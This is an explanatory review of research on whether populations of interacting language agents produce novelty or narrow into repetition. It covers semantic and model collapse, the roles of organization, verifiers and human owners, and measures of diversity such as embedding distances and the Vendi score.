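# Measuring Novelty and Noise in Populations of Interacting Language Agents

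## Language agents, populations, and what counts as new, useful or noise

A language agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, decides what to say or do next. Most agents work for a person, but since 2023 researchers have also put them in groups to talk, argue or work on problems, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Three or more agents connected this way form a population, and two form a pair. A population can write for a thousand rounds without human input. Researchers don't yet know whether any of that text is new and useful, or whether the agents only repeat themselves, rearrange existing material or wander aimlessly.

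### How a language agent works

A language model takes some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the example of "I went to the", which could continue with "market" or "beach". The same model can therefore answer the same question differently by chance. The text the model receives is its prompt. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. In most experiments with populations, the weights stay fixed while the agents run, so anything an agent seems to learn during a conversation must come through its prompt.

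In the scheme of Sumers and colleagues, an agent adds a memory, a set of actions and a repeating decision cycle to the bare model. One pass through the cycle is a turn. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) divides a turn into steps. When an input such as a message arrives, the program searches the memory for whatever seems relevant. The model receives the input, the retrieved memories and the current goal, and produces an action, which in a conversation is usually another message. The program then updates the memory.

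To save space in memory, many programs have the model summarize older conversation. Every summary drops some rare details, which leaves a more generic record of the past. Du imagines an assistant that is told on its first day never to call a company's live database directly. The instruction survives the first summary but is gone by the third.

When an agent talks with a person, each of the person's turns adds something that no model wrote, but in a population of agents, the prompt fills up with other agents' text. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, built a minimal version of such a population from three copies of a model, with no topic or goal. Each agent's prompt contains a fixed instruction, an assigned identity, the most recent messages and some older ones that the program retrieves from memory. The agents speak in random order, and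 a separate model routes each message. The setting is a closed loop because nothing comes in from outside.

If one of the three agents mentions a lighthouse, the word enters the other two agents' prompts and makes further talk of lighthouses more likely. Their replies then go into the first agent's memory, from which a later search may retrieve them. A remark that no agent takes up drops out of the recent messages and may never come back. Small preferences can add up in this way. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long texts became as they passed down chains of models. It found that the texts could move towards attractors, meaning kinds of content or style into which different starting points settle, and that the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length.

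### Five kinds of experiment

The experiments differ widely in how much outside input the agents receive. In free conversation, as in the study by Kong and colleagues, agents talk without a task. In a debate, they take sides on a question and answer one another for a set number of turns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two agents argue over 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, so their results concern pairs.

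In a simulated society, agents live in an environment where their actions have consequences. The best-known early example is a virtual town of 25 characters from 2023. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents on a grid gather energy, reproduce and die, and leave behind written artifacts that later agents can read and change. On an agent social network, such as Moltbook, agents publish posts and comment on each other's. A shared research platform gives agents open problems to solve. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes one such platform, EinsteinArena, which has a discussion board, a leaderboard and a public verifier for each problem. The verifier is a program outside the agents that checks or scores their submissions, which discussion alone cannot do.

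### An invented thread

Imagine a forum on which five agents discuss how a town library could get overdue books back.

The first agent proposes a text message to borrowers two days before the due date. Libraries have done this for years, so the post is not new, but it is useful because it serves the thread's purpose. The second proposes a stamp card like the ones cafés hand out, with a free paperback after ten punctual returns. This is recombination, a new arrangement of existing elements. The third agent asks why a loan needs a due date and suggests that readers keep a book until somebody else requests it. Nothing earlier in the thread suggested this, so the post has novelty, which always means newness relative to some body of earlier material.

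Then the fourth agent picks up the word "keep" and writes about how hard people find it to let go of things. After a few more replies like that, the thread will be about grief, although nobody gave a reason for changing the subject. This is drift, a gradual change that no evidence, goal or selection directs. The fifth agent posts "umbrella ledger violet ninety", which is noise, or variation that serves no purpose and that a reader can't learn anything from.

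The fifth post is also the least predictable, so ranking the posts by surprise alone would put it first. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, address this problem by requiring output to be learnable as well as novel to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Output is novel if, however much the observer has already seen, harder-to-predict output is still to come. It is learnable if seeing more of the past makes later output easier to predict. A television showing random static fails on novelty, since the observer soon knows all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, each switch is a surprise, but the output fails on learnability because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

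Whether a system's output counts as new or learnable depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student could learn a lot, and an alien with far greater knowledge might find nothing new in them. Learnable output isn't necessarily useful, since a reader could learn the rules of a pointless game.

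Drift is harder to spot than noise, because each post sounds reasonable. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out a simple case borrowed from population genetics. A program counts the words in a body of text, draws a new batch of words at random with those frequencies as probabilities, and then repeats the process on the new batch. The process favours no word over another, so a rare word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. Yet a word with frequency *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*M* of being absent from a batch of *M* words. For a word that makes up one in a thousand, and a batch of a thousand words, the chance is about 37 percent. If the new batch replaces all the old text, a word missing from it cannot appear in any later batch.

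Selection, the opposing force, occurs when people or programs filter what stays in circulation. In Riis's model, filters that reward quality, correctness or novelty preserve structure that unfiltered reuse would gradually remove. The model's agents are far simpler than language agents, and Riis does not claim that real language models follow the same equations.

### New to whom, and new in what way

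The idea in the third post was new to the thread, but some university libraries already lend books until another reader asks for them. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example of P-creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve. The comparison is imaginative even though Shakespeare made it first.

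Researchers who study agents distinguish P-novelty (new to the agent) from H-novelty (new in history). P-novelty is hard to apply to a language model, which has trained on a large share of what people have written, because it is unclear whether an idea in the training data has already "occurred" to the model. The practical solution is to compare an agent's output with its own earlier output, though the result still depends on what counts as a repeat. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models each propose 100 successive changes to a program that trains a small language model. When only the same change to the same value counted as a repeat, 84 to 96 percent of proposals were new. When any return to the same settings counted, the figure fell to between 22 and 48 percent. Their test of H-novelty is weak because it checks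 whether a model credits an outside source for the idea in its reasoning, and an idea without a credited source may still be old.

Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploring means finding ideas that the rules of an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, already allowed. Transforming changes the rules themselves. Chemists once took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that rule when he proposed that benzene was a ring, and this opened up a new field of chemistry. Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, since any small change to a rule permits something that was impossible before.

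Combining existing ideas can be creative, so the claim that language models "only recombine" is not a good reason to dismiss them, though people usually mean it as one. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump was a combination, and so was the picture of the atom as a small solar system. Boden says that combinational creativity is "not to be sneezed at", and points out that even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that rarer moments of transformation had opened.

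Boden contrasts a good combination with marbles shaken in a bag, because an intelligible link connects its ideas. The library's stamp card meets this test because cafés and libraries both want people to come back. In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds for a computer. A program could produce endless pairings, but it lacked the knowledge to generate and prune them so that many were worth having. Language models now contain much of that knowledge, and pruning has become the more interesting half of the problem. EinsteinArena has verifiers that can reject a bad combination, whereas a free conversation has only the other agents' reactions.

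### Comparing meanings by computer

Long simulations produce too many messages for people to read and compare, so researchers have a computer estimate how similar their meanings are. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 in Ko and Geiping's work) that represents its meaning. We can picture each list as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions, even if they share few words, as with "the novel is overdue" and "her loan ran out last week". Cosine distance measures how far apart two arrows point, regardless of their length. It is 0 when they point the same way and grows as their directions separate. Formulas for the variety of a whole group of texts build on these comparisons.

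Two texts can be a small distance apart because they share a topic, even if they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to unrelated prompts typically had a cosine distance of about 0.89, while answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt were typically only 0.28 to 0.30 apart. Two posts about overdue books will therefore be close together whatever they propose.

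### Three kinds of narrowing

"The agents have become less diverse" can mean that one agent covers a smaller range of meanings over time, that different agents have grown alike, or that separate runs of an experiment reach similar outcomes. Each can happen without the others.

An agent's output can settle even when there are no other agents to copy. When Kong and colleagues fed a single model its own output, the text moved away from its starting point at first and then slowed, much as it did in their groups of three.

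Agents can be alike before they interact. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, the 50 most similar answers to a request would all come from one model. On average they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the study's evidence that models generally answer alike is much weaker than it looks, partly because answers to the same prompt resemble each other anyway. But they also found that 80.5 percent of the 750 metaphors for time they collected from 15 models involved a river. None of these models had interacted with one another. A researcher who finds that agents sound alike after a long conversation therefore needs to know how alike they sounded at the start.

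Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate each other and repeated some of the debates three times. The repeats ended in comparable regions of meaning and style, while different models ended in different regions. When the researchers paired two different models, each tended to move towards the other's region, though unequally. Claude Haiku strongly shifted its partners' output, while GPT-4.1 nano's own output shifted easily.

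The range within a run can even grow while the range across runs shrinks. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a research topic and then write a proposal, with 50 separate sessions per topic. Ideas within a session spread out over successive rounds around an increasingly settled direction, but the pool of finished proposals across sessions could still contract. Observing only one session would therefore have given the wrong impression of the pool.

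### Semantic collapse and model collapse

Kong and colleagues use the term "semantic collapse" for a narrowing of meaning while a fixed model runs, even as the agents' vocabulary keeps growing. Their definition combines two of the narrowings above, decreasing exploration within a run and little separation between runs. The model's weights never change because it isn't retrained, so clearing the agents' memories and starting again brings back the original model.

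Model collapse happens through retraining and damages the model's weights. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the procedure. Early in such a process, a model loses rare content, for much the same reason that rare words vanish in Riis's calculation. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

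Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real systems. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, across 28 papers. They argue that many of the best-known results unrealistically assume that developers discard all earlier data after each generation, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stable training.

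*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) mathematically analyzes networks of models that train on one another's output. According to this analysis, a model can train entirely on another model's text without collapsing, provided that the other model draws only on stable sources.

The two processes may reinforce each other. Kong and colleagues suggest that text from a closed conversation could already have lost much of its range before anyone trains on it, so retraining would amplify that earlier loss. This link is still a hypothesis, because they kept their models' weights fixed in the conversations where they saw the narrowing.

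## Four answers to whether agent populations produce anything new

Researchers disagree about why populations narrow and what would prevent it. Some blame the closed loop itself, while others blame how designers organize the agents. A third group cares less about variety than about whether anything picks out the good results and keeps them. A fourth credits people with most of what is new.

### Closed populations narrow

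This view is older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. About a century later, Alan Turing compared such a machine, which responds to an idea and then falls silent, to a struck piano string. He asked whether a machine could instead be "supercritical", like a nuclear pile in which one neutron sets off a growing chain reaction. An idea put into a supercritical machine would lead to others, and those to more remote ones.

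If each idea prompts 0.8 further ideas on average, one injected idea leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or five ideas in all, and the cascade dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone should contain about 117 ideas.

Turing left the question open. Kong and colleagues answer that the populations they tested are subcritical, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. In a closed loop, agents write every message in response to a record that they wrote themselves.
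2. A language model tends to continue a record with whatever is already common in it.
3. Nothing from outside replaces the rare content that drops out.
4. So the range of meanings narrows.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Kong and colleagues suggest induction heads as a possible mechanism. These are components of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. None of the premises involves a second agent, so the argument applies equally to a model that talks to itself.

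The match with Turing's image is loose. Turing was concerned with the number of ideas, whereas Kong and colleagues measured how far apart their meanings were. A population could produce endless ideas within a small range of meanings. Kong and colleagues call their populations subcritical because disturbances, such as unrelated passages added to the prompts, had no lasting effect.

### The analogies from information theory

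Kong and colleagues also draw on several mathematical results, which they call analogies and not proofs because real agents don't fully satisfy the assumptions. They idealize a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

One result is the data processing inequality, *I*(*S*₀; *S*ₜ) ≤ *I*(*S*₀; *S*ₜ₋₁), where *I* is mutual information, the amount of information one state carries about another. A conversation can lose but never gain information about its starting point, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't contain more about the original than the first copy did. But a conversation can lose this information without becoming less varied. In a long series of coin tosses, the later tosses carry no information about the first, yet they stay as varied as coin tosses can be.

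The next analogy concerns variety directly. Under suitable conditions, the chain settles into a distribution *P*\* that further rounds don't change. Its entropy *H*, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, may then follow

*H*(*P*ₜ) ≈ *H*(*P*\*) + [*H*(*P*₀) − *H*(*P*\*)]·*e*^(−γ*t*),

where γ sets the speed. From this Kong and colleagues derive a "creativity horizon", the number of rounds for which a system can still produce meaningfully new content. It grows as (1/γ)·ln(Δ*H*₀/Δ*H*ₜₕᵣ), where Δ*H*₀ is the entropy that the system starts with above its resting level and Δ*H*ₜₕᵣ is the smallest excess that still counts. Doubling the starting excess adds only ln 2/γ rounds, which is about seven if γ is 0.1. A richer opening prompt would therefore gain little time. However, the same equation allows a population to widen. If it starts on one narrow topic, with less entropy than its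 resting level, its entropy will rise.

A related analogy uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a setting shifts the output. In the idealized chain, Fisher information can shrink by a constant factor every round, so the effect of the change fades. This reasoning applies better to a single change at the start than to a permanent change in the rules, which could move the resting level.

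The last analogy brings back Lovelace. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a machine *M* that starts from *x*₀, the output at round *t* satisfies

*K*(*x*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*M*) + *K*(*x*₀) + log *t* + *c*,

where *c* is a constant. Anyone who has the machine and its starting text can reproduce the output by running it for *t* rounds, so the only extra information needed is the number *t*. For a million rounds, that is about 20 bits. Language agents partly escape this bound because they pick tokens at random, and random choices add bits, although random bits alone are just noise. A more serious problem is that complexity doesn't measure value. A short program could in principle search through all possible proofs of a provable theorem until it found one, so by this measure the proof adds almost nothing to the theorem's statement. Mathematicians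 still want the proof.

Kong and colleagues accept that none of this makes narrowing unavoidable, so their case depends on their experiments. They also claim less than Lovelace did. They allow that populations may be good at recombining existing concepts, but they have doubts about what Boden calls transformation. They did not test whether populations can produce new knowledge.

### Organization decides

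Chen and colleagues argue that a single current model already produces good and varied ideas when it answers the same open question in many separate sessions, so a group mainly has to avoid losing that variety. But agents that read one another's ideas adjust to them, and the more tightly a designer connects the agents, the more their ideas change together. Chen and colleagues call this structural coupling. The variety of a group's ideas changes with its organization, even if the underlying model stays the same. They conclude that most of the loss comes from how agents interact and not from any inherent weakness of the model.

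Psychologists have seen similar failures in people. Brainstorming groups produced fewer ideas than individuals working alone, partly because people can't think up ideas while they listen to others. A common remedy, the nominal group technique, has everyone write down ideas privately before discussion. Group members may also defer to a high-status colleague whether or not that colleague is right. Agents have no careers to protect, so Chen and colleagues ask whether the pattern of contact is enough to cause the same failures. They think it is, and suggest that agents treat agreement as a sign of correctness and drop unusual ideas too early.

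This argument has a gap, because organization can explain why one group is more varied than another even if the model limits how varied either can be. Chen and colleagues partly concede this. Groups of models with heavy alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour to its developer's wishes, stayed in a narrow region under every organization they tried.

Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why contact can hurt a group whose members all behave sensibly. They use *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. One line of combinations leads to scissors and another to sheep, and a player needs both to make wool. If six agents all see each other's discoveries, they may all follow the first success and never explore the other line. Pairs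 that work apart can explore different lines, and an agent that occasionally visits another pair can bring the results together.

In the experiment, groups with this changing, partial contact beat fully connected groups, but only when the researchers imposed perfect copying by placing each agent's new items directly in its neighbours' inventories. When the agents had to copy for themselves, they did so slowly, and the pattern of contact made no difference. The explanation therefore applies best to agents that readily copy each other's discoveries. The agents in the experiment ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so today's agents may or may not do this.

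### Selection makes groups productive

On this view, a group can do well even if most of its ideas are poor or alike. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries*, compare most AI research systems to science before preprints and open datasets, because each run works alone and other agents can seldom build on its partial results. They argue that progress can accumulate across agents on EinsteinArena because the agents' attempts vary enough that one occasionally beats the best known solution, a verifier confirms the improvement however persuasive its author is, and a public record lets any other agent continue from there. The record includes a discussion board, where agents can explain failed attempts that a leaderboard would not show.

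Suppose a problem takes five successive improvements, and each attempt at an improvement has a one in ten chance of success. An agent that has to start over after every failure needs about 111,000 attempts on average. If a verifier confirms each improvement and a record keeps it, the average is 50. Real agents don't lose everything after each failure, so the true advantage of keeping a record is smaller, but the example shows why advocates of selection worry less about the average quality of ideas.

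Researchers who study human culture call this the ratchet effect, because a society that preserves its inventions doesn't slip back. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) applied the idea to small language models that solve math problems and check one another's answers. An answer enters the shared memory only if every agent other than its author approves it, and the agents then train on the memory's contents. The checking affected final accuracy more than any other component.

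Checking by peers is less reliable than checking by an outside program. Suppose each of three peers wrongly approves a bad answer 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it only 2.7 percent of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, the figure is still 30 percent. Zhuang therefore mixes different models to make shared errors less likely. The experiment measured skill on existing test problems, so it shows that a population can improve itself, but not that it can produce anything new to people.

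Selection is limited by its need for a criterion. A program can check an arrangement of spheres, but nobody has a comparable program for short stories or research questions. Bianchi and colleagues don't yet know how well their design would work outside mathematical problems that are easy to score. They also had to keep repairing their verifiers, and they worry that a leaderboard may push agents to pursue quick gains over promising directions that take longer to produce results.

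### People supply the novelty

On Moltbook, every agent has a human owner who sets it up and can keep steering it. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, found that output narrows there too, but a minority of agents remains varied and distinctive. Their interviews link this variety to owners who value novelty, supply broad or personal material, and change that material when the agent becomes repetitive.

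The argument is that agents can't reliably replenish variety by talking to each other, whereas people bring different experiences and interests. Any fixed stock of material eventually runs out, so people have to keep contributing even after a good initial setup. Lai and colleagues describe their findings as candidate mechanisms, not causal effects. The agents run on different models, which could account for some of the differences. Moltbook also doesn't record whether an owner wrote or edited a post, so some of the novelty may be human writing under an agent's name.

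Researchers who study mixed groups of people and AI systems see a different role for people. In the review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) distinguish the novelty of a single work from the diversity of a set of works. AI help can make each person's story more original while making all the stories more alike. In one experiment they describe, participants repeatedly rewrote one another's stories. Networks of AI agents started out more diverse than mixed networks, but the mixed networks later overtook them. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plot, so in this experiment people mainly supplied continuity and the AI agents supplied much of the novelty. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on who is in the group, in what proportions, and how they are connected.

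### Where the answers conflict

Some of these positions are compatible. Kong and colleagues limit their claim to closed loops, and Lai and colleagues describe what people might add once the loop is open. The two studies share two authors, Shiyang Lai and James Evans, so they don't independently confirm each other. Selection is also compatible with narrowing. A verifier's verdict is information that no agent wrote, so EinsteinArena isn't a closed loop. A search for the best arrangement of spheres can also succeed even if every agent ends up working on nearly the same arrangement.

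The dispute between Kong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues is harder to resolve because they have different situations in mind. A model that answers in separate sessions has no access to its earlier answers, whereas a model that talks to itself receives them as input at every turn. If the output of a model talking to itself stabilizes, other agents can't be the cause, but Chen and colleagues could reply that the model is coupled to its own earlier answers.

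The answers also conflict on openness. EinsteinArena shows everyone the best solution so far, and Bianchi and colleagues regard this as a main source of its progress. By the reasoning of Nisioti and colleagues, it could lead every agent to pursue the same approach. The work saved by sharing may well outweigh the variety lost, but testing this would require comparing open and partly closed platforms.

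It is also unclear whether a verifier can replace people. People chose EinsteinArena's problems and wrote its verifiers, and the platform doesn't require the people behind the agents to identify themselves. We therefore can't tell from its results what the agents would achieve without any human involvement.

The four views lead to different predictions about these cases. An asterisk marks a prediction that follows from a view's argument but that its defenders haven't made.

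| View | A single model talking to itself | A reorganized group | A group with a verifier | A group cut off from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed populations narrow | It settles, much as a group does | It still narrows | It may escape, because verdicts come from outside* | It narrows if nothing else comes in |
| Organization decides | It narrows if it builds on its own answers, but separate sessions stay varied* | It becomes more varied, within limits set by the model | It improves, but may get stuck if everyone copies the leader* | It can stay varied if agents work apart before sharing* |
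| Selection makes groups productive | It produces ideas, but progress doesn't accumulate without a check* | It does better only if more of its ideas pass the check* | It keeps improving as long as some attempts succeed | It can still progress on problems that already have a verifier* |
| People supply the novelty | It becomes repetitive once its material runs out* | It gains little that lasts unless people contribute* | It solves the problems it has, but people must supply new directions* | It loses variety over time, even if it starts out more varied than a mixed group |

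## Measuring how varied a population's output is

The four views predict different changes in variety, so testing them requires measuring it. Studies of agent populations use at least eight measures. These respond to different things, so the same conversation can look more varied by one measure and less varied by another.

### Counting words

The simplest measure is cumulative vocabulary, the number of different words that have appeared in a run so far. If *U*ₜ is the set of words in interval *t*, the vocabulary after *w* intervals is

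*L*(*w*) = |*U*₁ ∪ *U*₂ ∪ … ∪ *U*_w|.

Kong and colleagues compute a running count of new words after every ten rounds. A synonym raises the count just as a word for a new idea does. The count also never falls, so if a group ran out of ideas halfway through, it would at worst level off.

A population's vocabulary grows even when its words are drawn at random. By the same arithmetic as in Riis's model, the expected number of different words after *n* random draws is the sum of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* over all words, where *p* is each word's frequency. This number keeps rising as long as rare words remain undrawn. Kong and colleagues compared their conversations with random draws that used each run's own word frequencies. After 500 rounds, the conversations contained 3,572 different words on average, compared with an expected 3,382 for the random draws. The agents clearly outpaced chance only later,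 introducing 0.70 new words per 100 in the last 200 of 1,000 rounds, about twice the expected rate.

Chen and colleagues use a refinement that compares the number of distinct three-word sequences with the total number and gives common phrases less weight. It detects copied phrasing but, like the word count, misses paraphrases.

### Following a single run

To compare meanings, Kong and colleagues turn the text of each ten-round interval into one embedding *e*, scaled to length 1. The distance from the run's starting point is then

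*D*(*w*) = 1 − cos(*e*_w, *e*₁).

This shows how far a conversation has moved from its first ten rounds. If the distance stops rising, the conversation may have settled, or it may still be changing while staying about as far from its start. Two intervals that are each 0.2 from the start can be as much as 0.72 from each other.

The distance between successive intervals, 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁), detects movement that the first measure misses, but it can miss slow drift. Eleven steps of 0.01 in the same direction take a conversation 0.99 from where it began. Large steps can also mislead, because a group that alternates between two topics keeps taking them without moving to new topics. Both measures also reduce ten rounds of talk to a single average, so they can't show whether those rounds contained one idea or twenty.

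### Comparing separate runs

For two runs *i* and *j*, the distance at interval *w* is 1 − cos(*e*_iw, *e*_jw). Averaging this over all pairs of runs shows whether groups that never met produced output with similar meaning, but not how varied each group's own output was. Three groups each stuck on a different subject will look diverse, and so will two groups that discuss the same subjects in a different order.

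The measure is also imprecise with few runs. Most of the experiments by Kong and colleagues have three runs per condition, which form only three pairs. In a separate check with six runs per model, the average standard error (the typical size of a chance error) was 0.066 for three runs and 0.033 for all six. The distances are often between 0.2 and 0.3, so an error of 0.066 is large.

### The average distance between texts

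Mean pairwise distance is the average cosine distance over every pair of texts in a set. Lai and colleagues measure the spread of an agent's posts in a week with a formula that looks quite different:

*D*_within = 1 − (*nR*² − 1)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of posts and *R* is the length of the average of their embeddings. If all the posts point in the same direction, the average has length 1 and the spread is 0. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel out and *R* shrinks.

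The two measures are identical. Three posts might have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers in each pair and adding the results gives cosines of 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives distances of 1, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.533.

To use the formula, we average the embeddings instead, which gives (0.533, 0.6). Then *R*² = 0.533² + 0.6² = 0.644, and the spread is 1 − (3 × 0.644 − 1)/2 = 0.533. The results match because squaring the length of a sum multiplies every embedding by every other one, so *R*² includes all the pairwise cosines. The formula takes much less computing because 1,000 posts form 499,500 pairs but have only one average.

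Chen and colleagues also use 1 − φ, where φ is the average cosine similarity between each text and the average of the whole set. For embeddings of length 1, φ equals *R*. Mean pairwise distance and 1 − φ always rank sets of equal size in the same order, so agreement between them is not independent evidence, although Chen and colleagues present them as complementary.

Mean pairwise distance becomes less sensitive as variety increases, as *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out. In a large collection split equally between two unrelated ideas, the average distance is 0.5. With four ideas it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. Going from 100 ideas to 200 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995.

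### Distance to the nearest posts by others

An agent can write varied posts that all resemble what other agents write. To detect this, Lai and colleagues find the five closest posts by other agents in the same week, with at most one post per author, and average the distances:

*D*_peers = (1/5*n*) Σₓ Σ_y *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* runs over the agent's *n* posts and *y* over the five nearest posts to each. Without the limit of one per author, a single agent that repeated itself could fill all five places.

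An agent that posts the same peculiar sentence every day will score high on distance from its peers and zero on weekly spread. Across the study's 30,076 agents, rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the agents in the top fifth for weekly spread, 37 percent were not in the top fifth for distance from their peers.

A post's five nearest neighbors also tend to be closer when there are more posts to compare it with, so a growing platform could appear to become more uniform even if no agent changed. In any week with more than 250,000 posts, Lai and colleagues therefore compare each post with a random sample of 250,000. To compare agents, they convert the distances to percentile ranks within each week, which removes changes that affect the whole platform. They study trends with the raw distances, because ranks would also hide a narrowing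 that every agent shared.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score of a set of texts is the number of completely different texts that would be equally varied. It is *n* if all *n* texts are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. Friedman and Dieng borrowed the measure from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species.

The calculation starts with a table *K* of the similarities between all texts, with 1 for identical meaning and 0 for unrelated meaning. We divide the table by *n* and find its eigenvalues λ, numbers that show how the set's content divides among independent directions of meaning. They always add up to 1. The score is

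*VS* = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

Suppose a forum contains four posts, two identical ones that propose reminder messages and two identical ones that propose stamp cards. If the two proposals count as unrelated, the table divided by four is

```
1/4  1/4   0    0
1/4  1/4   0    0
 0    0   1/4  1/4
 0    0   1/4  1/4
```

Multiplying this table by the column (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (½, ½, 0, 0), which is half the original column, so ½ is an eigenvalue. The column (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a second eigenvalue of ½. The eigenvalues can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the other two are 0. The sum in the formula is then −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, and the score is exp(ln 2) = 2, which matches the two distinct ideas in the forum's four posts.

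If three posts proposed reminders and one proposed a stamp card, the eigenvalues would be ¾ and ¼ and the score would be about 1.75, because most of the posts share one idea. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. For these four posts, the order-0 score is 2, since it counts both ideas equally, while the order-2 score is 1.6. Low orders should therefore be better at detecting the loss of rare ideas. However, order 0 is of little use for real texts because it counts even a slight rewording as another idea.

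The Vendi score can distinguish between sets that have the same mean pairwise distance. In the forum with two pairs of duplicates, four of the six pairings of posts are 1 apart and two are 0 apart, so the mean distance is 0.67. Four different posts that each have a similarity of one third to the others also have a mean distance of 0.67, but their Vendi score is about 3.5, compared with 2 for the forum with duplicates.

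A bigger set can reach a higher score, so fair comparisons need samples of equal size. Kong and colleagues draw ten blocks of 16 tokens from each phase of a conversation, compute the score, divide it by ten, and average the result over 200 draws. This prevents longer messages from affecting the result. But 16 tokens are only about a dozen words, so the result reflects variety in sentence fragments as well as in ideas.

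### Checking the measures against judgments

Chen and colleagues asked five PhD students in AI which of two sets of research proposals contained more diverse ideas. Each student judged 100 pairs of sets without knowing what kind of group had produced them. The set with the higher Vendi score was the majority's choice in 87 percent of comparisons, compared with 82 percent for 1 − φ and 81 percent for mean pairwise distance. Guessing would have matched the majority about 50 percent of the time. With so few comparisons, the Vendi score's lead could be due to chance, but all three measures clearly track something that experts recognize as diversity. All the proposals were coherent and on topic, so we can't tell from this result how the measures handle nonsense.

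Kong and colleagues tested whether larger distances between intervals correspond to larger differences in meaning. They chose 200 pairs of intervals from across the full range of distances. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how similar the texts in each pair were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing the distances. The rank correlation between distance and rated similarity was −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with lower similarity. The two models gave the same rating to 68 percent of the pairs. No people rated the pairs, so the test would not reveal a blind spot shared by language models and embeddings.

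*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 measures in a more demanding test. The researchers built several series of five collections, each containing 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Within a series, they varied only one ingredient of diversity, either the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how different the topics were from one another. They checked whether each measure put the five collections in the right order. Averaged over the three ingredients, the correlation with the right order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on these sentences than on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

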